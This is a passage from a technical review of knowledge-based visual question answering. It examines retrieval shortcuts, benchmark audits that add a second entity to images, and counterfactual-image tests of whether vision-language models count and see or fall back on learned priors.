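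The wrong articles that the retrievers return are better evidence. A retriever that relies on the visual shortcut should return the article about the pictured entity, such as the reservoir. Even after training on RETINA, MuKA ranked that article first more often than the right one. Lee and colleagues report that in 11.3% of all cases, MuKA retrieved the pictured entity's article and left the right one out of its first five results. These were 78% of the cases in which it retrieved the pictured entity's article, so it retrieved that article in about 14% of all cases. MuKA's first five results missed the right article for 78% of the seen questions and 90% of the unseen ones, so most of its failures must have another explanation. Some may come from looser visual matches, as when it returned articles with pictures of similar trees or snowy landscapes.

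### What extra pictures recover

MIMIR extends MuKA by storing pictures of related entities with each article, about four on average. The article about the Pennine Cycleway can then include a photograph of the reservoir. Both systems score an article $D$ against a query $Q$ with

$$s(Q,D)=\sum_i \max_j \operatorname{sim}(q_i,d_j),$$

where the $q_i$ are vectors for the image and the question, and the $d_j$ are vectors for the article's text and pictures. Each query vector contributes its best match anywhere in the article. With the extra pictures, the photograph can match the stored picture of the reservoir while the question's words match the article's text.

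Recall@5 roughly doubled on seen articles and more than quadrupled on unseen ones. To test whether the gain came only from storing more data, Lee and colleagues gave MuKA an equal number of cropped and flipped copies of each article's main picture, and its recall on seen articles fell from 20.8% to 17.2%. Replacing 30% of MIMIR's extra pictures with pictures of unrelated entities lowered its recall from 43.2% to 36.8%. The gain therefore depends on the pictures showing things the article is about.

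MIMIR has a built-in advantage on RETINA, however. Qwen2.5-32B lists the related entities both for the benchmark's questions and for MIMIR's extra pictures, so MIMIR will often have stored the entity in a question's photograph. Lee and colleagues argue that Wikipedia's own links could replace these lists, which would make a fairer test. But MIMIR did well on RETINA even when trained only on InfoSeek, reaching 35.2% on seen articles and 32.7% on unseen ones.

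MIMIR still relies heavily on the image, keeping just over half of its recall on RETINA when the question was removed. A photograph of the reservoir can now lead to any article that has a picture of the reservoir, and the system needs the question only to choose among them. In RETINA, the article about the pictured entity is also never the right one, so a system could learn to avoid that article, which would lower its performance on InfoSeek. Lee and colleagues recommend using RETINA alongside the older benchmarks, which would expose this habit.

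### A second entity in the picture

Ma and colleagues kept the original questions and articles but added a second entity to the picture. They joined a photograph of the target to another photograph, side by side. For Elk Lake, one version adds a different lake on the left, and the question gains the cue "on the right". Another adds a lizard and leaves the question unchanged, because only one half of the picture shows a lake. The answer stays the same in both versions. They made both versions for 1,604 InfoSeek questions, with these results:

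| | Original picture | Second entity of the same kind, with a cue | Second entity of a different kind, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1, first search | 43.1% | 14.7% | 20.4% |
| EchoSight's accuracy | 38.7% | 15.9% | 17.8% |
| IBA's accuracy | 40.1% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Wiki-PRF's accuracy | 43.9% | 23.6% | 25.9% |

These scores may be too low for Wiki-PRF, which can search several times with different tools. Its overall score on the original pictures includes 1.6% on numerical questions, compared with 52.9% on the slightly larger repaired set. This gap suggests a scoring error.

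The first search uses only the image, so a cue such as "on the right" can't help it. The fall in recall therefore shows a limit of searching by image alone, not that a model misunderstood the cue. If the search recognised one half of the picture at random, it would find the right article half as often as before, for a recall@1 of about 21.6%. With a different kind of entity, recall@1 was close to this, at 20.4%. On E-VQA, recall@1 fell by more than half, from 12.8% to 3.5% with the same kind of entity and 2.9% with a different kind.

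EchoSight's re-ranker does receive the cue. When the right article was among the 20 from the first search, the re-ranker picked it about 63% of the time with the original pictures, 59% when the picture also showed a different kind of entity, and 41% when it also showed another of the same kind. These are rough estimates from the published figures. With a lizard beside the lake, nearly all the loss in accuracy came from the first search. With two lakes, the re-ranker also did worse, which suggests that it made little use of the cue, although two lakes are also harder to tell apart.

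People answered samples of these questions far more accurately. On InfoSeek, they got 86.0% right when the second entity was of the same kind and 89.5% when it was of a different kind. On E-VQA, they got 87.5% and 96.0%. However, they received a passage about the right entity, so they didn't have to search for one and could often answer without deciding which half of the picture mattered. Their scores therefore show that most of the questions still had a clear answer, but don't measure how well people would do the whole task. Some questions did become unclear. For example, a photograph of the London skyscraper 30 St Mary Axe also shows other buildings, so "on the right" wasn't enough to identify which building the question was about.

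### How much of the fall comes from joining pictures

A joined picture has an unusual shape, and the target fills only half of it. To measure the effect of the layout, Ma and colleagues also joined the original photograph to a blank panel and to a copy of itself. The InfoSeek results were:

| Joined to the original photograph | Recall@1, first search | Right entity in Wiki-PRF's final evidence |
|---|---|---|
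| Nothing | 43.1% | 48.3% |
| Blank panel | 26.2% | 37.0% |
| Copy of itself | 36.9% | 52.3% |
| Entity of the same kind | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Entity of a different kind | 20.4% | 17.6% |

A blank panel lowered recall@1 by 16.9 points, which is 60% of the fall caused by adding a second entity of the same kind and 74% of the fall caused by adding one of a different kind. A copy of the target in that panel lowered it by 6.2 points, or 22% and 27% of those falls. The encoder describes the whole picture with one vector, so an empty half weakens the target's share of that vector. A copy has a smaller effect because it fills both halves with the target. The blank panel is probably the closer comparison, since a second entity also takes up half of the picture. With either control, a good part of the fall in the first search is unrelated to telling two entities apart.

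Wiki-PRF's later searches give clearer evidence of the second entity's effect. They fully recovered the points lost with the copy, but Wiki-PRF still lost 11 points with the blank panel and about 30 with a second entity. Wiki-PRF has a tool for locating an object in the picture, which could have separated the two halves. It used this tool 383 times on the original pictures, but only 266 times when the second entity was of the same kind as the first and 212 times when it was of a different kind. Ma and colleagues think this is because Wiki-PRF's training rewarded only right answers, so it never learned when locating the object would improve a search.

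A stricter test would ask two questions about the same picture, one about the object "on the left" and one about the object "on the right". A search that uses only the image returns the same first article for both, so its pair accuracy would be zero. The picture's layout would also be less likely to explain the score, since it would be the same for both questions.

### Letting the question into the search

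WikiSeeker, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, uses the question in the first search. A VLM rewrites the question to include details from the image. For example, it identifies "this facility" as the Roue de Paris, a Ferris wheel. The system then compares the photograph with stored pictures and the new question with stored text. If all the vectors have the same length, it ranks the results by

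$$\alpha\,s_{\text{image}} + (1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{text}},$$

where the two $s$ terms are the similarities and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the image. Setting $\alpha = 1$ would search by the image alone. The best values were 0.59 on E-VQA and 0.63 on InfoSeek, and using only the image or only the text gave worse results.

Rewriting the question raised recall@1 from 28.0% to 44.1% on E-VQA and from 53.5% to 67.0% on InfoSeek. The rewritten question often names the pictured entity, which gives the search another way to identify it. On a benchmark with one prominent entity per picture, that can raise recall even if the rest of the question adds nothing, so these gains don't show that the system made more use of the rest of the question.

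Cropping the picture before searching is another possible remedy. VC-VQA, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues (a different team from the auditors), includes 20,000 questions about pictures with several people or things. Ma's team compared a single search, which averages the vectors for the image and the question, with an agent that plans several steps and can crop the picture. The agent found the right evidence for 37.7% of questions that describe the entity by its appearance, compared with 33.1% for the single search. For questions that describe it by a fact, the figures were 34.6% and 26.5%. The agent also searched more often and could change its queries, so these modest gains may not come from cropping.

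### Guessing among what is visible

When a picture shows several people, a model may be able to guess the answer without finding a document. In one VC-VQA question, the model has to name the colour of the clothes worn by the person born in the United States. It is meant to find out who was born there and then look for that person in the image. But if the picture shows three people, the model can guess from at most three likely answers.

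When such questions asked only for the visible detail, Qwen3.5-9B answered 75.5% correctly and Qwen3.5-27B answered 81.4%, without retrieving anything. The researchers then also asked for the person's name, as in who was born in the United States and where they are in the picture. Accuracy fell by 35.2 points to 40.3% for the smaller model, and by 36.6 points to 44.8% for the larger one. The researchers attribute the high original scores to guessing among the few visible options.

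Random guessing can't explain all of the difference if three people is typical. If the smaller model knew the answer to 40.3% of the questions and guessed among three options on the rest, it would score about 60%, well below its actual 75.5%. The larger model would score about 63%, compared with its actual 81.4%. The models may have picked out the right person from partial knowledge, such as a familiar face or a national uniform, without recalling a name. Such answers count as wrong when the name is also required. The 35 to 37 points are therefore an upper limit on what guessing contributed.

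A blind test would miss this shortcut and others that depend on the image. Requiring the name makes guessing harder, but it also makes the score depend more on recognition, which is already a common cause of errors.

### What the answering model needs the image for

Once a system has found the right passage, the answering model may not need the image at all. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving models the question with retrieved text and varying how much of the text was correct. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with and without the image, with two text-only models. Accuracy was:

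| Share of correct passages | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with image | 22.75% | 41.26% | 48.27% | 68.99% | 88.46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text only | 19.44% | 41.75% | 49.20% | 70.82% | 91.10% |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 18.51% | 40.48% | 48.80% | 70.88% | 92.99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.77% | 42.52% | 49.31% | 70.80% | 93.45% |

Zhu and colleagues say the text-only models take the lead at 0.3, but LLaMA is still behind there. All three lead from 0.4 onwards. The fairest comparison is between Qwen2.5-VL with and without the image. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when every passage was wrong but raised it by 2.6 points when every passage was right.

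This makes sense for questions such as "Who designed this church?" If the search returns a passage about the right church, it has already identified the building, and the answering model only has to find the architect's name in the passage. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the image is then a distraction. When the passage is about the wrong church, the model may still recognise the building from the image and answer from what it learned in training.

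Accuracy in this experiment depends almost entirely on the share of correct passages. If $\rho$ is that share, and $A_1$ and $A_0$ are a model's accuracies with only correct and only incorrect passages, then

$$A \approx \rho A_1 + (1-\rho)A_0.$$

This formula matches every result to within about 1.2 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, which is not given the photograph, finding the right passage for another 10% of questions would raise accuracy by about 7 points. A better score may therefore come from better image search, even if the answering model understands images no better.

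Text-only models have a less consistent advantage when the documents come from real retrieval. On E-VQA, the text-only Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.97%, and a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 51.81%. On InfoSeek, the VLM led by 38.19% to 35.46%, and it kept a small lead after both models had further training. WikiSeeker uses both kinds of model. A VLM checks the retrieved text, and the text-only model answers if the text looks sufficient. Otherwise, the VLM answers. This combination scored 55.62% on E-VQA and 44.72% on InfoSeek, slightly better than either model alone.

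A right answer doesn't prove that the search succeeded, either. In the audit's E-VQA results, Wiki-PRF answered 32.8% of questions correctly on the original pictures, but its evidence included the right entity for only 17.9%. When the pictures also showed a second entity of the same kind, it answered 23.1% correctly and found the right entity for only 4.9%. At least 18% of the questions were therefore marked correct without the right entity in the evidence. The model may have used its own knowledge or a matching fact about another entity, or the marking may have been lenient. On RETINA's seen questions, GPT-4o scored 35.6% without any retrieved documents, while the older VLM VILA-13B scored 32.7% with the documents that MIMIR found.

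Reporting accuracy separately for questions where the search did and didn't find the right article would show how much of a score came from retrieval.

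## When the image contradicts what is usually true

A model that answers correctly without finding the right document may have relied on what it already knew. Testing it on an ordinary photograph can't show whether it also used the picture to find the answer. Suppose the photograph shows a rabbit and the question is how many ears it has. A model that counts the ears answers "two", but so does a model that recognises a rabbit and recalls that rabbits have two ears.

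A counterfactual image is made or edited to contradict what is usually true of its subject. If a model is asked how many ears a four-eared rabbit in a picture has, counting leads to "four" and recall leads to "two", while "three" suggests a miscount. The earlier variants, such as a ladle in place of a spoon, or a bowl in place of a tennis ball in a FixQ variant, contradict only a familiar answer, because a ladle on a table is not unusual. A four-eared rabbit contradicts a fact, so it tests more directly for the knowledge-recall shortcut. The test is narrower than KB-VQA, though, because the question needs no outside knowledge.

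### Counting ears, legs and wheels

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of images this way. An image generator made an ordinary picture of each subject, then edited it to change the number of one part while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background. A parrot went from two legs to four, and a car from four wheels to six. People checked every pair, and the generator redid any that failed until they passed. The models then chose among four counts, which always included the usual one and the one in the picture.

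Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the counterfactual ones. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the counterfactual images (their prior-following rate) and some other wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of the errors matched the usual count. If the models had picked wrong options at random, only a third of the errors would have matched it. Results were similar when the models had to write the number themselves.

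People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures overstate how well one unprepared person would do. Each is based on the majority vote of 25 people per image, and everyone had first passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were counterfactual. The scores do show that the right answer is visible in nearly every picture.

The two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 (both released in mid-2026), did worse on the counterfactual images than the best open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on the counterfactual ones. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for these tests, so the scores may understate how well the two proprietary models do when they reason first.

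The researchers then tried several ways to make the models rely more on the picture:

| Change | Models | Accuracy on counterfactual images | Usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject's name with a general word | 16 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
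| Let the model reason first | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Redirect attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

Calling the parrot "this animal" made almost no difference, so the models seem to recall the usual count after recognising the parrot in the picture.

The last change concerns attention heads, units inside a model that move information from one part of the input to another. A head gives each patch of the image a weight,

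$$A_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

and adding $\log \alpha$ to $z_j$ multiplies the top of the fraction by $\alpha$. If the patches showing the ears have 10% of the total weight, $\alpha = 3$ raises their share to 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 25%.

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models already hold the visual evidence but underuse it. They tried 12 settings on each model and kept the best, so 3.3 points is close to the most this method achieved. Even if they are right about those images, their conclusion leaves most of the 42-point drop unexplained.

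### Three-legged birds

An earlier study, *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), found much lower scores. It tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered images of animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. All five models answered every question about the unmodified images correctly. When the researchers added one leg to each animal, average accuracy was 1.01% for birds and 2.50% for mammals. Average accuracy across all seven kinds of image was 17.05%, and 75.70% of answers matched what the researchers had predicted from the usual version or the surrounding pattern.

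That average combines very different tasks. The models scored 50.87% on the optical illusions, which is about chance, and leaving these out lowers the average to 11.4%. They scored 2.26% on boards with an extra or missing row or column, which have enough rows and columns to make counting itself difficult.

The patterned grids cast more serious doubt on whether knowledge causes these errors. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model could have learned what they usually look like. In each grid, one cell broke the pattern. The models counted its contents correctly only 22.44% of the time, often giving the number that fit the neighbouring cells. A model can therefore overlook an odd detail without recalling any fact about the subject.

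Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21.09 points, which suggests that backgrounds encourage the usual answer. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell. Models may reason longest about the questions they find hardest, so the fall doesn't prove that too much reasoning hurts accuracy.

CounterCount tested different models, often on easier pictures, so the difference between 1.01% and 49.5% doesn't measure a year's progress. Its models answered correctly for 82% of the altered buildings, such as a cottage with three chimneys, but for only 20% of the altered bugs.

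### Checks before blaming a prior

A model may give the wrong count because it can't make out the ears, or because it avoids saying anything absurd. A right answer can mislead too, if the model never knew the usual count. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *VLind-Bench*, test for these possibilities in stages. One example uses the Statue of Liberty:

1. **Knowledge.** Given an ordinary picture, the model must judge that the statue holds a torch and not a sword.
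2. **Perception.** Given a picture of the statue with a sword, the model must agree that the statue is there and deny that an umbrella is.
3. **Acceptance.** The model gets the same picture with a sentence saying that the statue holds a sword, and must answer according to that sentence.
4. **Language prior.** The model must now answer from the picture alone.

A model passes a stage only if it judges both a true and a false statement correctly. The final score covers only the cases in which the model passed the first three stages.

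Counting only the cases where a model passed the earlier stages can change how two models compare. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B passed the last test almost equally often over the whole benchmark (20.9% and 21.0%), but on those cases LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%. These scores cover at most about a quarter of the benchmark for LLaVA and a sixth for InstructBLIP. The two models are also scored on different cases, which is a weakness of conditional accuracy. GPT-4o scored 89.8%, the highest among the 2023 and 2024 models that Lee and colleagues tested.

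The perception stage is too easy to pass in this example, because its question is about the statue and not the sword. A model that can't identify the sword would pass, and if it then answered "torch", it would seem to be following a prior.

The counting studies have the same gap. Their results on ordinary images show that the models have learned the usual counts, but not that they can count the altered parts. A model that cannot reliably count a beetle's legs in a picture might reasonably default to six, so poor counting might not produce the spread of wrong answers that Alzahrani and colleagues argue it would. CounterCount's results are consistent with this explanation, since accuracy on counterfactual images fell from 69% when there were two parts to count to 20% when there were seven or more.

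A better control would be an invented object with no usual number of parts. If a model can count four prongs on such an object but answers that a four-eared rabbit has two ears, the error probably comes from what it learned about rabbits rather than from an inability to detect four parts.

### Whether a closer look helps

If models overlook the altered part, enlarging it should help. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing What Is Actually There* with PriVE-Bench, which has 1,469 counterfactual items about missing parts, counts, clothing, common objects and brain scans. The models saw the counterfactual image alone, alongside the original, or with visual aids such as a crop or a zoomed-in panel.

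| Model | Original image | Counterfactual image | Usual answer to counterfactual | Change with both images | Change with the better of crop and zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +7.8 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +0.7 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | +10.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | +9.5 | −2.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | +4.4 | +0.5 |
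| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | −8.0 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | +11.4 | −0.7 |

The last two columns give changes in accuracy on the counterfactual items, in percentage points. Close-ups helped the two proprietary models, but even the better kind of close-up lowered accuracy for five of the six open models. On counting questions, zooming in lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. InternVL3.5-38B gave the usual answer less often when given a crop, but it mostly switched to unclear or irrelevant answers rather than correct ones.

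The gains for GPT-5 and Claude may be larger than a working system would achieve, because Sun and colleagues placed the crops around parts they knew had changed. The counterfactual scores are probably lower than they would be in normal use, because the prompts stated the usual fact before the question. Some items may also be hard for other reasons, since GPT-5 missed 21.7% of the questions about the original images, where the usual answer was right.

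### When the image wins

With colours, by contrast, the image often overrides what the model remembers. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was, the models usually said blue. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they often said blue too. Accuracy on such questions fell from over 90% with ordinary pictures to between 17.7% and 55.7% with recoloured ones.

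For the internal analysis, Lietzow and colleagues kept only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, showing that it could identify the altered colour, recall the usual one and give either as an answer. The counting studies did not include these checks. For the smallest Qwen model, the filter left at most 83 of the 469 pictures.

They then ran the model on both questions about the same picture and copied the output of one attention head from one run into the other. To measure the effect, they used $\Delta$, the model's preference for the usual colour over the altered one:

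$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}.$$

The source is the run that supplies the copied output, and the target is the run that receives it. Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 in a run where the question asks about the usual colour and −4 in a second run where it asks about the picture. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first lowers $\Delta$ from 4 to 0, then $R$ is 0.5, so that head alone accounts for half the difference.

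Only 2.5–4.8% of heads had a strong effect, most of them in the second half of the network. Switching off the heads that promoted the source run's answer changed 68–96% of the models' correct answers about usual colours, but only 0.8–7.5% of their correct answers about the picture. The models therefore seem to give the visible colour by default and need these heads to give the usual one. The pattern was similar but weaker on small sets of other strange images, such as a snowplough clearing sand.

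The two questions also differ in wording, so some of these heads may respond only to the word "usually". The researchers also selected heads by keeping the question the same and changing the image. Switching off the heads selected this way changed 1.8–40.6% of answers about the picture, so at least some models also depend on particular heads to answer from the image.

Colour may be easier for a model to recognise than a count. A blue strawberry is blue all over, but to count a rabbit's ears a model has to find each one and keep a total. Models may rely on memory mainly when the visual evidence is weak, which would fit both sets of results. However, the two studies used different models, and Lietzow and colleagues excluded pictures for which a model wrongly gave the usual colour when asked what it saw. The heads they found may have nothing to do with counting errors.

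The colour results matter for KB-VQA because a model that sees a blue strawberry and answers "blue" when asked for a strawberry's usual colour has identified the colour in the image correctly but failed to use its stored knowledge. This error is the opposite of the knowledge-recall shortcut, and a test in which the image always shows the right answer would not detect it.

### Strange pictures and sensible guesses

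Counterfactual images come mostly from image generators, which also struggle with unusual subjects. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 110 of 302 generated counting images (36.4%) were good enough to use, compared with 120 of 135 colour images (88.9%). An extra ear may look badly attached, or an edit may distort the rest of the animal. A model could then answer wrongly because the image is poor, or correctly by detecting the flaw.

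That study therefore ran its ordinary images through the same image model so that both sets would look alike. CounterCount also used one generator for both images in a pair, but only the counterfactual image went through the editing step. Replacing the ears in some rabbit images, while keeping the number of ears the same, would measure the effect of editing alone.

Another objection is that trusting memory is often sensible. Most photographs that seem to show a three-legged dog show a dog with one leg hidden. Suppose one dog in 1,000 has three legs, and a model sees three legs on 95% of those dogs and on 5% of four-legged ones. The share of dogs that really have three legs, among those that appear to, is

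$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.9\%.$$

"Four" is then the better answer. The models in CounterCount did give the usual count more often when a part was missing (64–67% of the time) than when parts were added (22–36%). However, the checkers had rejected pictures in which the edited part wasn't clearly visible.

But a model that weighs the evidence this way should change its answer when told that unusual pictures are common. If a tenth of the dogs in the test have three legs, the share rises from 1.9% to 68%. CounterCount warned models that some images were altered, yet accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. The models either made little use of the warning or recognized the altered parts too poorly for it to help. A score of 49.5% on such pictures is weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary photographs, where the usual answer is nearly always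 right.

### Changing the clue that a model names

An edit can test a model's use of the image without creating an impossible animal. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, asked models to explain their answers and then changed the visual evidence they cited. The benchmark has 300 items, 160 of them from OK-VQA. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
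2. A language model picks up to two visual details from the explanation.
3. An image editor changes one of those details, and a program checks that the change is mostly in the right place.
4. The model answers and explains again, and a language model judges whether both responses fit the edited picture.

In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, but the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings. An unchanged answer can sometimes be correct. For example, a car without headlights is still a car, so a model that recognised it by its headlights, tyres and windscreen passes if it keeps the answer and stops citing the headlights once they are removed.

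For each of $k$ edits, the judge gives the answer a score $AC_i$ and the explanation a score $EF_i$, each 0 or 1. The overall score is

$$CCS = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} AC_i \, EF_i,$$

so an edit earns credit only if both responses fit. Average scores on the OK-VQA items ranged from 0.46 for Gemma3-27B to 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over the whole benchmark, with one edit per item, Gemma's answers fitted the edited picture 62% of the time but its explanations only 46%. Models therefore sometimes give an acceptable answer while still citing something that is no longer there.

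Ding and colleagues chose items that were sensitive to such edits, and a model can also fail because it misreads the new detail, so the results don't show that models take shortcuts on 39–54% of OK-VQA questions. A model's pass is also weak evidence that it avoided a shortcut, since its explanation can fit the picture without describing how it reached its answer.

The automatic checks are reasonably accurate but not exact. When two people agreed on whether a response passed, the automatic score matched their judgment in 83 of 88 cases. However, an edit could pass the location check even if nearly 30% of the area outside the target had changed. Keeping the same image editor but replacing the language model that picked the details and judged the responses lowered Gemini's score on the full benchmark from about 0.60 to 0.54.

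Small differences between models are also hard to interpret because each model is tested on different edits. A model that outputs "it has strings" may get a harder test than one that mentions the whole racket. Also testing every model on the same edited pictures would show how much of the difference comes from the details each one mentioned.
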